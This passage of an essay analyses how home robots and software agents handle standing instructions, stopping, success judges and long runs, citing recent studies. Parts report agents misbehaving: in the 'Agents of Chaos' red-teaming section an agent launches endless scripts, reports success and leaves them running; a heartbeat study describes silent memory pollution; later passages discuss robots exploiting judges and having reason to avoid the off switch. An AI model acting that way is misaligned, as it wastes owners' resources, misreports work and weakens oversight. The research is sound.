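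Some designs already include a way to signal that there is nothing to do. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a separate module watches a person at a desk and returns the number of one task for the robot, or −1 if nothing is worth doing at that moment. Jang and colleagues want future policies to output an explicit decision about whether to start, but they conclude that for the policies they tested, any guarantee has to come from outside the policy.

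Stopping a job halfway is also harder than preventing it from starting. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a test in which one policy begins a task and a second, trained not to do that task, then takes over. Some of these second policies left the stove alone when they had control from the start but turned it on every time they took over midway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. Swapping in a policy that would never have started the task is therefore not enough to cancel it, and the robot also needs a safe way to put things down.

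### Carrying on without the cup

A robot can also make all the movements of a job without getting it done. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this false completion in *ReViP*. They define it as a state in which the policy has in effect stopped, because its movements no longer change much, but the cameras show that the goal is unmet.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the policy's use of readings from the robot's own joints and gripper. In one experiment, they made a real arm's gripper close just before it reached a cup. The joint readings then looked like those of a robot holding a cup, while the camera showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the destination with nothing in its gripper. When they blanked out the joint readings, it did this in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the rest, but its success rate in normal use also fell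 from 70% to 40%.

This is almost the reverse of the story about Chelsea Finn's robot, which fooled its own cameras. Neither source of information is enough by itself to judge whether a job is done, and a policy can learn to rely too much on either.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a second model that infers the stage of the task from the scene, for example that the gripper isn't holding the cream cheese. Its output adjusts how the policy processes its camera images. In eight simulated tasks where objects fell, swapped places or moved, the average success rate rose from 36% to 59%, or to 62% with a larger second model. On real robots it rose from 62% to 88%, with the biggest gains when someone made the robot drop the object. These figures measure finished tasks, so they are indirect evidence that false completion became less common.

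Another approach is to have the policy itself indicate when to stop. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds two numbers to each movement the policy plans, a stop signal and a failure signal. A high stop signal with a low failure signal means the job is done. If both are high, the job has failed for good. If only the failure signal is high, something has gone wrong that the robot can still fix. The first two cases correspond closely to "succeeded" and "aborted" in ROS 2.

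The training method gets its "stop" labels from the ends of recorded demonstrations, so nobody has to mark the moment of completion by hand. A policy plans a short block of movements at a time, and near the end of a demonstration the block runs past the last recorded movement. Engineers normally fill the gap by repeating that movement. Liu and colleagues do this too, but they label the filled positions "stop". They also add recordings of failures and recoveries, and keep the policy from imitating the movements in the failures.

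Tests covered five real tasks, including opening a drawer and putting a flower in a vase, with 30 trials each. The average score for completing the task rose from about 6.1 to 7.7 out of 10. Judging by the published scores, the signals identified the outcome within three seconds in about 143 of the 150 trials, an error rate of just under 5%. Most of the improvement in task scores came in unfamiliar conditions. The flower task's score rose from 2.0 to 8.0 in unfamiliar conditions and fell slightly, from 9.3 to 8.7, in familiar ones. In a large simulated test of recovery from mistakes, the gain was small, from 32.7% to 34.8% of tasks.

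The signals help the robot do the task as well as report on it. When Liu and colleagues stopped the movement-planning part from using them, the signals stayed as accurate, but the score for the flower task fell almost to its level without them.

A simpler add-on, described in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), leaves the policy unchanged. It compares the current camera image with stored images of finished tasks and stops the robot when they match closely enough. On one set of simulated tasks, this alone raised the success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%, because fewer runs continued until the step limit. The method suits jobs that always end the same way. A living room can be tidy in many ways, and a stored image of one of them wouldn't help much once the furniture has been moved.

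It isn't settled whether the stop signal should come from inside or outside the policy. In *SEES* (2026), a small component added to a fixed policy timed the end of tasks better than an outside model watching the scene. However, this was a single comparison in simulation, and it didn't show that the robot completed more tasks.

### How often a judge is wrong

Companies increasingly use a general model to monitor the robot and judge whether it has succeeded. Google DeepMind (2026) called success detection "the engine of autonomy" when it introduced an earlier version of its planner. According to Hansen and Xu, the current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, uses video instead of still images, so it can detect a failure such as a spill while the robot is still working.

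Independent tests suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how familiar the setting is. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Models were fairly reliable when the answer depended on where an object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where it depends on whether two parts are properly in contact. Tidying mostly involves the easier kind of question, such as whether the toys are in the bin. Checking that the bin's lid has latched is harder, because a latched lid looks much like an unlatched one.

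Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports better results from a model trained on about 52,600 recorded attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot it had trained on, but 78.2% on robots and laboratories it hadn't seen. Before this training, the model did slightly better on the unfamiliar ones, at 79.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% and 77.8% on the same two sets, although it received fewer images of each attempt. Some endings are also unclear to people. The person who labelled 200 videos from hobbyists and other users couldn't determine the outcome in 65 of them.

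An error rate of 5% per judgement is therefore realistic for a good judge in a familiar setting, but optimistic for a robot on its first day in a new house. If the robot makes one judgement at each of its 24 daily checks and errors are independent, at 5% it makes 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 errors a day on average. The chance of a day without errors is 0.95^24, or about 29%.

| Chance of error per judgement | Errors per day | Days without an error |
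|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 22% | 5.3 | 0.3% |

To get through 95% of days without an error, the robot could make only about one error in 470 judgements. None of these judges is nearly that accurate.

An error under a standing instruction often matters less than the same error in a single job. If the robot misses the blocks at 10:30, it looks again at 11:00. With a 5% error rate, missed messes add less than two minutes to the average wait during the day. But if the owner has given it a single job, such as "tidy the living room", and the robot wrongly decides that it has finished, nothing prompts it to look again.

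Checking again helps only if the second check can give a different answer. A block under the couch is out of view at every check, so the robot could miss it all week. Adding more models as judges may not help much either. When Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three best models, balanced accuracy was 78%, against 76% for the best one alone. That gain is much smaller than the tenfold cut in doubt from each check in the cauldron example. Showing the model only the relevant part of the image gave a similar gain, 2.3 points.

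The opposite mistake is to judge a tidy room untidy. If the room is tidy at 20 of the 24 checks, a 5% error rate produces one false alarm a day. The planner then starts a run when there is nothing to tidy, and hands control to a policy that has never learned to stay still. The robot might put away a jigsaw puzzle that someone is halfway through. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to output "success" when the evidence is unclear. If the same holds for rooms, the robot will miss real messes more often than it reports false ones, which is better for most families.

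### Endings that come from outside

This evidence poses the most difficulty for the view that a task differs from a standing instruction because it has an end. InternVL was given tasks with a definite end, and in about half the cases where it reached that end, it carried on until it hit the step limit. Someone who holds this view can correctly reply that Drexler's services have limits on time as well as on results, and that a timer works whether or not the robot detects that it has finished. But an engineer can put the same timer on every run of a standing instruction, so the timer doesn't separate the two kinds of command.

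The policy does nothing between jobs, and a timer or planner handles all the waiting. This gives some support to the view that a standing instruction is a series of jobs, and to the comparison with a thermostat. But a thermostat only has to measure one number, which it does well, while the series of jobs depends on how well the robot judges when each one should start and end. The guarantee of k-maintainability also assumes that the robot knows what state the room is in. A robot that fails to detect three toys on the floor will follow its rule correctly and do nothing.

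There is little sign so far of robots continuing a finished task to become more certain that it is done. The models that failed to stop were wandering rather than checking their work, and most false reports of success came from models that had done nothing. Better judges of success could change this. RoboJev gives a probability of success, and a robot programmed to keep working for as long as that number could rise would continue after the job was done. Chen warns that a robot using such a score might exploit the judge's mistakes or stop too early. Having the robot stop at a fixed probability would prevent the endless effort, but not the exploitation.

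These tests make a system's behaviour harder to interpret, though none of them measures how far ahead it looks. When an arm run by one of these policies starts work without an instruction, or keeps moving after the job is done, the likelier explanation is that the policy's training recordings never included a robot standing still. An observer could easily mistake this behaviour for a sign that the robot has a goal of its own.

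## What keeps running in always-on robots, and how machines behave over long runs

The software that manages the robot's wait between jobs must also store the standing instruction, since the policy isn't running for most of the day. Where it stores the instruction affects how easily an owner can find, change or cancel it.

### An instruction in a text file

In *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026), the robot company Astribot describes PHILIA, a system in which one assistant runs several household robots. The assistant, an extension of OpenClaw, talks to the user, makes plans, and remembers preferences and past tasks. Each robot has a "gateway", a program that reports what the robot can do and carries out the assistant's requests. At most one job that moves the robot can run at a time, and the gateway accepts commands to stop or cancel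 it.

The assistant stores facts about the user and what Astribot calls "persistent instructions" in a long-term memory file. The file is plain text, so people can read and edit it. If an owner told PHILIA to keep the living room tidy, the instruction would probably become a line in this file. The gateway would receive only single jobs. The policy would have even less information, because its memory covers only the last 128 time steps.

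A stop command ends one robot's current job, but nothing in Astribot's description suggests that it also deletes the standing instruction from the assistant's memory. If a timer wakes the assistant every half hour, an owner who stops the robot at 10:35 may see it start again at 11:00. To cancel the instruction itself, the owner has to delete it from the memory or tell the assistant to drop it.

The assistant also doesn't read the whole file every time. It searches for entries that seem relevant and reads only those. Unlike a thermostat setting, which always applies, an instruction in the file could therefore have no effect for months, then apply again when the owner mentions something related.

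Astribot's demonstrations, such as clearing a table and packing a backpack, start with a person's request, so they don't show how PHILIA behaves when left alone. Its measurements cover how accurately requests are sent to the right place. In a test with 483 utterances, the five largest models chose the right capability for 89% to 94% of the requests meant for a robot. They were slightly less accurate at identifying which robot the user had named, getting 83% to 89% of 65 cases right. That could matter for cancelling, because a stop command applies to only one robot.

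*ABot-Claw* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also extends OpenClaw to groups of robots, with a memory that different kinds of robot share. If a standing instruction is stored in a shared memory, it stays in place for the other robots when one is switched off. Asking whether the robot is an agent with a lasting goal may then be a mistake, because the robot could be a tool that starts and stops while the assistant keeps running, perhaps on a computer in another room.

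### A timer that asks what needs doing

The instruction in the file has no effect until something prompts the model to act on it. In OpenClaw this can be the heartbeat, a standard prompt that the software sends the model every half hour. The prompt contains instructions to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and give a fixed all-clear reply if nothing needs attention. The software discards all-clear replies, so the user normally sees nothing.

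An ordinary timer starts a particular job, such as vacuuming at 10:00. The heartbeat starts a model that decides whether there is a job and what it is. How much the model decides depends on the checklist file:

| Checklist file | What happens at each heartbeat |
|---|---|
| Lists tasks with their own intervals | The model gets only the tasks that are due, and doesn't run if none are |
| Contains general reminders, such as looking for anything urgent | The model judges what needs doing |
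| Exists but is empty | The model doesn't run |
| Doesn't exist | The model runs and decides what to do |

The last two rows could surprise an owner. Emptying the file stops the heartbeat from doing anything, but deleting the file gives the model more freedom than before. The proper way to turn off the heartbeat is to set its interval to zero.

The user can also ask the agent to rewrite the checklist when it goes out of date, and OpenClaw's documentation includes suggested wording for this. The agent would then write the standing instruction as well as carry it out, and after a few months the checklist might contain little that the user had asked for.

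According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, each run can last at most ten minutes or the interval between runs, whichever is shorter, unless the user sets another limit. On the living-room schedule of 24 checks a day, the model could therefore work for at most four hours a day. This fits the view that a standing instruction is a series of jobs that end.

In the default setup, however, the runs are not separate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that a heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversations and reaches the model much as a user's message would. What the model reads during a heartbeat can stay in the session, pass into long-term memory and affect what it does days later, even if the user never saw it. They studied a version from January 2026. A home robot might read a note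 on the fridge during the 11:00 check and act on it the following week.

Users can avoid most of this by choosing a fresh session for each run, which also costs less. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat with the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for one with a fresh session and a short prompt. At 24 heartbeats a day, that is 2.4 million tokens with the full history and at most 120,000 with fresh sessions. A robot that remembers the household, which customers may want, therefore costs more to run.

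### Queues, schedules and models that decide

"Always on" can mean that a robot works day and night because there is a queue of work, because a schedule keeps starting it, or because a model keeps generating new tasks for it.

| Arrangement | What continues between jobs | What determines that there is a job |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading trailers or sorting parcels around the clock | A queue | The arrival of a trailer or parcel |
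| Home cleaning sold by the hour | A schedule of bookings | The customer's booking |
| OpenClaw with timed tasks | A schedule | The clock |
| OpenClaw with general reminders or no checklist | A schedule that wakes a model | The model |
| PHILIA, as demonstrated | An assistant and its memory file | A request from a person |
| An experimental robot vacuum | A model that chooses between modes | The model |

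The warehouse jobs in the first row are the least like a lasting goal, although they may involve the longest hours. The work continues as long as trailers keep arriving. If they stop, the robot has nothing to do, and a simple queue gives it no way to look for more. Company figures for hours worked or parcels sorted are evidence of reliability and demand, but they don't show that the robots hold a goal between parcels.

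Cleaning by the hour is even further from a standing instruction, since the customer pays for a fixed amount of time per visit. A customer who books every Tuesday has created something like a standing instruction, but it is stored in the company's booking system, and the robot doesn't need a record of future visits.

The vacuum in the last row comes from *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026). GPT-4o controlled a small wheeled robot with the chassis of a robot vacuum, choosing between observing, cleaning and docking. To observe, the robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures, which the model uses to decide what to do next. The model continues to check pictures during cleaning and can interrupt the job. In a real living room, it put off cleaning when someone was watching television, started when the person was looking at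 a phone instead, and held off when a dog was moving about nearby.

The vacuum's prompt includes a standing instruction to maintain cleanliness while respecting the owner's values. The prompt gives this goal no endpoint, but docking currently stops the robot altogether, so the model can end its own run by docking. Abbo and colleagues made only a few informal observations, so they can't show how often the model would do this over a month.

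### Standing instructions in simulated homes

Most research on how robots behave over long runs uses simulation. In *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots several standing instructions at once. They wrote 19 instructions for their simulated home, including "If the cabinet is open, close it" and one saying that the mug should always be on the coffee table.

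The ExRAP planner splits each instruction into a question about the home and a job to do if the answer is yes. For the mug, the question is whether it is out of place, and the job is to put it back. A maintenance goal has the same two parts, a condition and a recovery goal, but ExRAP derives them from ordinary sentences.

The robot can't see the whole home at once, so it answers many of the questions from memory. ExRAP stores what the robot has seen as short facts with timestamps, such as "the mug was on the desk at step 12". When a new observation contradicts an old fact, ExRAP discards the old one. A language model then estimates how likely each condition is to hold. Because facts become less reliable as they age, ExRAP throws out any estimate that has become more certain without new evidence.

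ExRAP chooses an action by scoring how much each option would help with the jobs now due and how much it would reduce uncertainty about all the instructions. The robot may therefore walk to the kitchen partly because it hasn't looked at the cabinet for a while.

Yoo and colleagues compared ExRAP with several other planners, of which LLM-Planner did best. The table shows results for five instructions at a time. "Completed" is the share of due jobs that the robot finished, and "delay" is the average number of steps from when a condition came true until the robot had dealt with it.

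| How often the home changed | ExRAP completed | LLM-Planner completed | ExRAP delay | LLM-Planner delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 8 steps | 61% | 41% | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Every 6 steps | 55% | 40% | 11.3 | 15.9 |
| Every 4 steps | 50% | 35% | 8.6 | 14.9 |

When the home changed every 6 steps, ExRAP took an average of 11.3 steps to deal with a change, so one or two more changes had usually happened by then. The home never stayed the same long enough for the robot to catch up. Falling behind in these conditions doesn't count as a failure under Baral and colleagues' standard of k-maintainability, but an owner might still consider it one.

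ExRAP's memory components made a large difference. In a home that changed every 4 steps, removing the rule about certainty cut the share of jobs completed from about 50% to 28%. In a home that changed every 6 steps, letting the robot explore only when no job was due cut the share from 55% to 41%. The experiments used small, older language models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current planners, but memory should help any robot that can't see the whole house.

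This complicates the argument from k-maintainability that a robot can carry out a standing instruction without tracking anything over time, since a robot that has to search for the mug does better if it remembers where it has looked. ExRAP's memory goes back a long way, but it hardly plans ahead, since it estimates only how much the next action would improve its knowledge. Long memory is the less worrying of the two properties relevant to the fourth view.

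The list of 19 instructions accidentally includes two that can conflict. One is to keep the mug on the coffee table, and the other is to put every visible mug in the microwave to sterilize it. Yoo and colleagues used three, five or seven instructions at a time, so perhaps no robot ever received both. A robot that did could carry the mug back and forth for ever. It would satisfy both instructions as expressed in the notation G F p, because the mug would keep returning to both the table and the microwave. If the same two commands were terminating tasks, the robot would move the mug twice and stop.

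### A robot with no instruction

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied robots that receive no instructions. Such a robot watches a household, learns its routines and moves objects to where it expects people to want them. For example, it might put a cereal bowl on the counter before breakfast. Since the robot has no command that could specify an end point, its behavior depends entirely on the model.

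Researchers have usually tested these systems on recordings of what people did at home. The system predicts where someone will move an object next, and scores well if the prediction matches the recording. Patel and Chernova argue that this is misleading because a real robot would change the home, and the person would react. They let the robots act in three simulated households over several weeks. They used GPT-4o mini to generate the simulated user's response each time the robot moved something. The user could accept the move, undo it or put the object somewhere else. They also tried a simpler scripted user, who followed the usual routine and picked objects up from wherever the robot had left them. Every five days, they retrained each system on everything that had happened so far, including the robot's own actions.

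The main measure was the number of actions the robot saved the user, minus those the user needed to undo its work, as a percentage of the actions the user would have taken alone.

| System | Net actions saved, user who reacts | Net actions saved, scripted user |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, Patel and Chernova's own system | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted to predict the user's next moves | −174.5% | 19.5% |
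| A robot that knows the future | 44.4% | 51.3% |

With STREAK in the house, a user who would normally make 100 movements had to make about 260, even though Patel and Chernova had limited it to two actions per time step to keep its behavior from becoming unmanageable. STREAK did well on recordings, with an F1 score of 0.677, but scored only 0.002 with the user who reacts. The F1 score combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of the user's actions it caught, and a perfect score is 1.

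The errors compounded because each misplaced object made the home look less like the homes the robot had learned from, which made its next prediction worse. Retraining didn't break this cycle, since the new data came from days the robot had disrupted. GAP avoided it partly by working out what the user was trying to do, such as have breakfast, instead of just predicting the next movement. It also learned which of its placements the user accepted, and left an object alone for a while after the user rejected a move.

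This is the best evidence so far against treating a standing instruction as just a series of jobs. Putting a bowl on a counter is a small job with a clear end, and the user can correct a single mistake with one movement. The harm came from effects that carried over between jobs, through the state of the home and through retraining, so testing one job at a time would have missed it. It didn't require any robot to plan far ahead or protect a goal.

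A robot with the instruction "keep the living room tidy" should be less prone to this problem because it can compare the room with a fixed condition, whereas STREAK had to infer what people wanted from how they behaved. The simulated user was also unusually patient, and a real family would probably have switched the robot off. Patel and Chernova want studies with real users to check their results.

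### Long jobs that do end

Long runs are difficult even when the task has an ending. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a test made up of 300 long household tasks in simulated homes. A typical task has about nine goals. In one task, the robot has to prepare a study by putting a laptop and a mug of pens on a desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp. People need more than 500 steps for a task, and models often take over 2,000. A run lasts until the model ends it or reaches the limit of 16,000 steps.

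The best system combined GPT-5 with a planner, two kinds of memory and a critic that looks for mistakes. It left 59% of the relevant objects in the right state, compared with 93% for people, and completed the whole task in 16% of cases. If each of nine goals had an independent 59% chance of success, the system would complete fewer than 1% of tasks, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

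Memory and planning also mattered here, raising another model's score for individual objects from 6.1% to 51%. This supports the view that the important difference isn't in the command. Developers have a reason to build systems that remember thousands of steps even if every task they sell ends.

*Robots That Last*, by He, Zhou and colleagues, argues that the field should aim for robots that stay safely useful for days or months, accumulate memory and adapt as people's preferences change. The paper contrasts this with simply making episodes longer and resetting the robot after each one. Resets have a safety advantage, though, because they prevent a mistake in one run from affecting the next. STREAK would have done far less damage if the house and the training data had been restored every night.

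### Software agents that people left running

Software agents have behaved more oddly over long runs, but their behaviour is weaker evidence about robots. People notice a forgotten robot because it gets in the way, whereas a forgotten program can run on a server for years at almost no cost.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and wide access to their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave. In one set of tests, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried to get two of them, Ash and Flux, into endless loops.

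| Request | What happened | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for recently changed files until nothing has changed | Ash checked less and less often for about three minutes, then reported that the files were stable | Ash |
| Record the time of each check in a file, and watch the file in case it goes out of date | Ash started two scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete | Nothing |
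| Contact Flux and compare notes on recent projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | Flux, after about six minutes |
| Reply whenever the other agent posts a message, and ask a further question | The agents talked for at least nine days and designed a protocol for working together | The owner |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents turned short tasks into permanent processes. That seems a little unfair, because the requests to watch a file and to reply to every message had no stated end, and the agents carried them out more or less literally. When a request did have a stated end, "until nothing has changed", Ash finished the job and stopped by itself. On this reading, the tests give slight support to the view that the ending of a command matters, but each request was tried only once and the requests also differed in other ways.

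How Ash carried out the second request is more troubling. It set up two scripts to do the watching, which couldn't detect whether it had become pointless, and then reported success. When the researcher later asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash replied that it would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to manage or stop. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Flux likewise set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

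A task can end but leave a recurring job running. Suppose an owner tells a home robot to make sure the blocks are in the bin by dinner. If its planner can use the scheduler, the robot might set up an hourly check, detect the blocks in the bin at 18:00 and report success, while the check keeps running for the rest of the year. A log of finished runs would not show this, so the owner would have to look at the list of scheduled jobs.

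These loops used few tokens. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000, which is less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with a full conversation history. The conversation was endless only in that each message prompted another, much as each new mess prompts another tidying.

People can also easily see a loop where there isn't one. Shapira and colleagues designed these tests after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other. The agents' alarmed owner took Flux down, but a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

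The agents generally showed very little initiative. They could have used their memory, heartbeats and scheduled jobs to write a list of steps towards a goal and work through it over several days. Shapira and colleagues found that they rarely or never did this, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run at first, which may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade during the study. Memory and a timer were evidently not enough to make these models pursue a goal from day to day. Newer models might behave differently with the same memory and timer.

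### The missing comparison

No study appears to have given the same robot the same job both as a standing instruction and as a task that ends. Yoo and colleagues used only standing instructions, Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that end, and Patel and Chernova gave no instruction. Shapira and colleagues used both kinds of request, but for different jobs and without a robot. None of the three robot studies measured whether a robot acts to avoid being switched off.

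The experiment would be fairly easy to design. On some days, a program would send the robot "tidy the living room" at 24 scheduled times. On the other days, the owner would say "keep the living room tidy" at 8:00, and a timer would wake the planner at the same 24 times. The messes would be the same. The testers could count how often the robot did a job nobody had asked for, rearranged the room in a way that only helped later runs, or changed its own schedule. If a standing instruction is just a series of jobs, the counts should be about equal on both kinds of day.

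An experiment would have to vary memory separately from the command. A planner that keeps a standing instruction in its session usually keeps other things there too, so in a simple comparison the effect of memory might look like the effect of the wording. Testing each of the two commands on a planner that starts afresh and on one that remembers earlier runs makes four conditions.

Small differences would take time to detect. Suppose the robot did an unrequested job in 5% of runs under one command and 10% under the other. The testers would need about 430 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 24 runs a day, one robot would take 18 days per condition, or about ten weeks for all four, and longer if runs on the same day tend to resemble each other. A simulator could finish much sooner.

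A planner that starts afresh would probably behave the same under both commands, because at 10:30 it would receive nearly the same text either way. If the planner with a memory behaved differently only when its session contained the words "keep the living room tidy", that would be the first direct evidence that a command's lack of an ending changes what a robot does.

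## Whether a standing instruction can be given an end

An owner could say "keep the living room tidy for a week, then ask me again". If any standing instruction can be given an expiry date like this without changing how the robot works, the lack of an end is only a convention, and a company could turn an agent into a service by changing a setting. If the date changes what the robot does, or makes the instruction useless, there is a real difference between standing instructions and tasks that end.

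### What retires a maintenance goal

A maintenance goal can end when nobody needs it any more, when the person who wanted it releases the robot from it, or when it becomes impossible.

Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, distinguish two ways a maintenance goal can be complete. It is "recovery complete" when the agent has restored the condition after a lapse, and "permanently complete" when it is no longer relevant, so the agent can stop upholding the condition. In their example, a Mars rover has to keep its battery at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. After exploring the rock, it estimates that the battery goal is 50% permanently complete. It then finds four targets in the canyon, so it has done only one of five things, and the estimate drops to 20%. The end of a maintenance goal can therefore move further away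 while the agent works. Similarly, if a household robot is told to tidy up until the children can do it themselves, the birth of another child postpones the end of the task.

Release needs a second party. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, describe a promise in which a debtor x tells a creditor y that, once a condition l holds, x will sustain m until a discharge condition d comes true. The promise also has a failure condition f. They write it as S(x, y, l, m, d, f), and their example is a gardener who agrees to keep a lawn green:

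| Part | In the lawn example |
|---|---|
| x, y | The gardener and the owner |
| l | They have agreed on a contract |
| m | The lawn is green |
| d | The contract has expired |
| f | The lawn is dead |

The lawn can turn brown for a while without the gardener violating the commitment, as long as the gardener treats it. The owner can release the gardener at any time, but the gardener violates the commitment by cancelling after the contract has taken effect.

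Telang and colleagues treat this commitment as separate from any goal the debtor adopts to keep it. A release always ends the commitment. Dropping the supporting goal is reasonable too, but a programmer may leave out the rule that does this. An owner could therefore cancel the instruction and the robot could still keep tidying the room.

A standing instruction can end when it becomes impossible to carry out, as with the dead lawn. The robot has to distinguish a condition that is false now from one that will always be false, and if it judges wrongly, it may give up on a room that only looks hopeless. An instruction can also end when nobody needs the room tidy any more, but the robot could misjudge that too. Release is the safest of the three because it doesn't depend on the robot's judgement, though the message does have to arrive. Telang and colleagues assume that both parties always agree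 on the state of the commitment, and a dropped network connection could break that assumption.

### "Unless and until"

Let r mean "the owner's release has taken effect", and let p mean "the room is tidy, or will be within k minutes if nothing interferes". As with "always p", defining p as just "the room is tidy" would be too strict. Logicians write "p holds unless and until r" as p W r, where W is the "weak until" operator. This formula requires p to hold at every moment before r first becomes true, and forever if r never does.

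Under an ordinary standing instruction, r occurs only if the owner cancels. With an expiry date, r also occurs when seven days pass without a renewal. The formula and what the robot must do before r stay the same, but if the owner does nothing, the robot stops after seven days instead of carrying on.

The date also changes what a record of the robot's work can settle.

| | No expiry | Expiry after 7 days |
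|---|---|---|
| Each mess must go eventually | No finite record proves or refutes success | A robot that does nothing all week can pass |
| Each mess must go within k minutes | One overdue mess refutes success, but nothing proves it | The week's record settles it either way |

The top right cell may look odd. If each mess only has to be cleaned up "eventually, unless the instruction ends first", and the instruction is certain to end, the robot can stay on its charger until Sunday night and still comply. An expiry date therefore makes a deadline for each mess more important. With both, the owner can check after a week whether the robot did what it was supposed to do.

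Telang and colleagues also define when one commitment is stronger than another. By their definition, a promise to keep a lawn green for 30 days is stronger than the same promise for 7 days, and a promise with no end is stronger than both. On this account, an expiry date weakens a commitment without making it a different kind of thing.

Under this definition, if the creditor releases the debtor from a commitment, every stronger commitment between them has to end too, because a stronger one would immediately bring the weaker one back. Suppose an owner cancels "keep the living room tidy" but has forgotten an older instruction to keep the whole ground floor tidy. Software that follows this rule would end both instructions, whereas deleting only the cancelled one from a memory file would leave the robot tidying the living room under the older one.

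### The living-room instruction with limits

A cautious owner might give the robot this version:

"Keep the living room tidy. Check it at most 24 times a day and spend at most 10 minutes on each run. Work only in the living room. Stop after 7 days unless I renew this. If someone in the house undoes your work three times, pause and ask me."

The robot can now work at most 4 hours a day, and at most 28 hours over 168 runs before the owner has to renew the instruction.

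| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 24 checks a day | A planner that wakes itself more and more often | Scheduled jobs that the planner sets up on another machine |
| 10 minutes a run | Endless rechecking, or wandering around a tidy room | Harm that takes less than 10 minutes, such as locking the toy box |
| Living room only | A night spent measuring the walls of every room | Effects elsewhere, such as an online order for a second toy box |
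| 7 days unless the owner renews | An instruction that runs for years after everyone has forgotten it | Anything the robot does during the week, and changes that outlast it |
| Pause after three undoings | A robot and a resident who keep reversing each other's work | Mistakes that nobody notices or bothers to undo |

Some of these limits make the service worse. If a birthday party leaves 40 minutes of tidying and the robot starts at 15:00, the limit on each run splits the work into four runs and delays the finish from 15:40 to 16:40. "Living room only" needs an exception if the owner wants the robot to take dirty cups to the kitchen.

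The pause is the hardest to get right, because the robot has to distinguish an objection from ordinary life, such as a child tipping the blocks out again to play. Suppose the robot finds something to tidy in 4 of its 24 daily runs, and a resident innocently reverses one in ten of those. A count of undoings kept over the whole week will reach three in about 54% of weeks, while a count restarted each morning will reach three in about 3% of weeks. The daily count seems much better, though it would miss a resident who moves the same lamp back once a day.

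Only the expiry gives the instruction an end. The limits on run length and place would be just as useful in a task like "tidy the living room", which ends without an expiry.

The expiry doesn't change how the robot works during the week if its planner starts afresh at each check, because only the scheduler uses the end date. If the planner counts later runs, the effect is small. For the robot with the misplaced toy box and a discount factor of 0.9, the expiry changes the decision only in the last three of the 168 runs, when too few remain to make up for the effort of moving the box. At the start of the week, the later runs are worth 9 minutes in total with or without the expiry, to within a millionth of a minute, so the robot has just as strong a reason to avoid the off switch.

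A shorter term would do more to discourage some plans. For example, moving the charger to a better place is worthwhile over a week but not over a day. But an owner who has to renew the instruction every morning might as well give the robot a task that ends, such as "tidy the living room".

### An aisle that nobody is watching

Suppose a warehouse manager puts the same seven-day limit on "watch aisle 4" and forgets to renew it. The robot stays on its charger, and a drum starts to leak overnight. In a home, the mess on the floor shows that the robot has stopped. In the warehouse, the manager gets no spill reports, just as when the robot is watching a dry aisle, and so may not notice that it has stopped until somebody slips.

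More frequent renewal doesn't solve this. Suppose the manager forgets 1% of renewals, and each lapse lasts until the next renewal is due. With weekly renewals, the aisle is unwatched 1% of the time on average, in rare gaps of a week. With a renewal at the start of every eight-hour shift, it is still unwatched 1% of the time on average, but in shorter gaps. With 21 shifts a week, the chance of at least one gap in a given week is about 19%. Shorter gaps are probably better for spills, but people who must press a button 21 times a week will soon press it without thinking.

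The software can warn the manager a day before the instruction expires and again when it lapses. But the program that sends these warnings must itself keep running, and nobody would want it to expire. Moving the standing instruction from the robot to a simpler program improves safety but doesn't eliminate the standing instruction.

Prohibitions are a clearer exception. "Never go into the nursery" and "Stay away from people on the stairs" are standing instructions too, and a robot that dropped either after seven days would be more dangerous than before. Expiry dates suit instructions to do things, especially when a lapse does little harm and is easy to notice.

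### Who renews it

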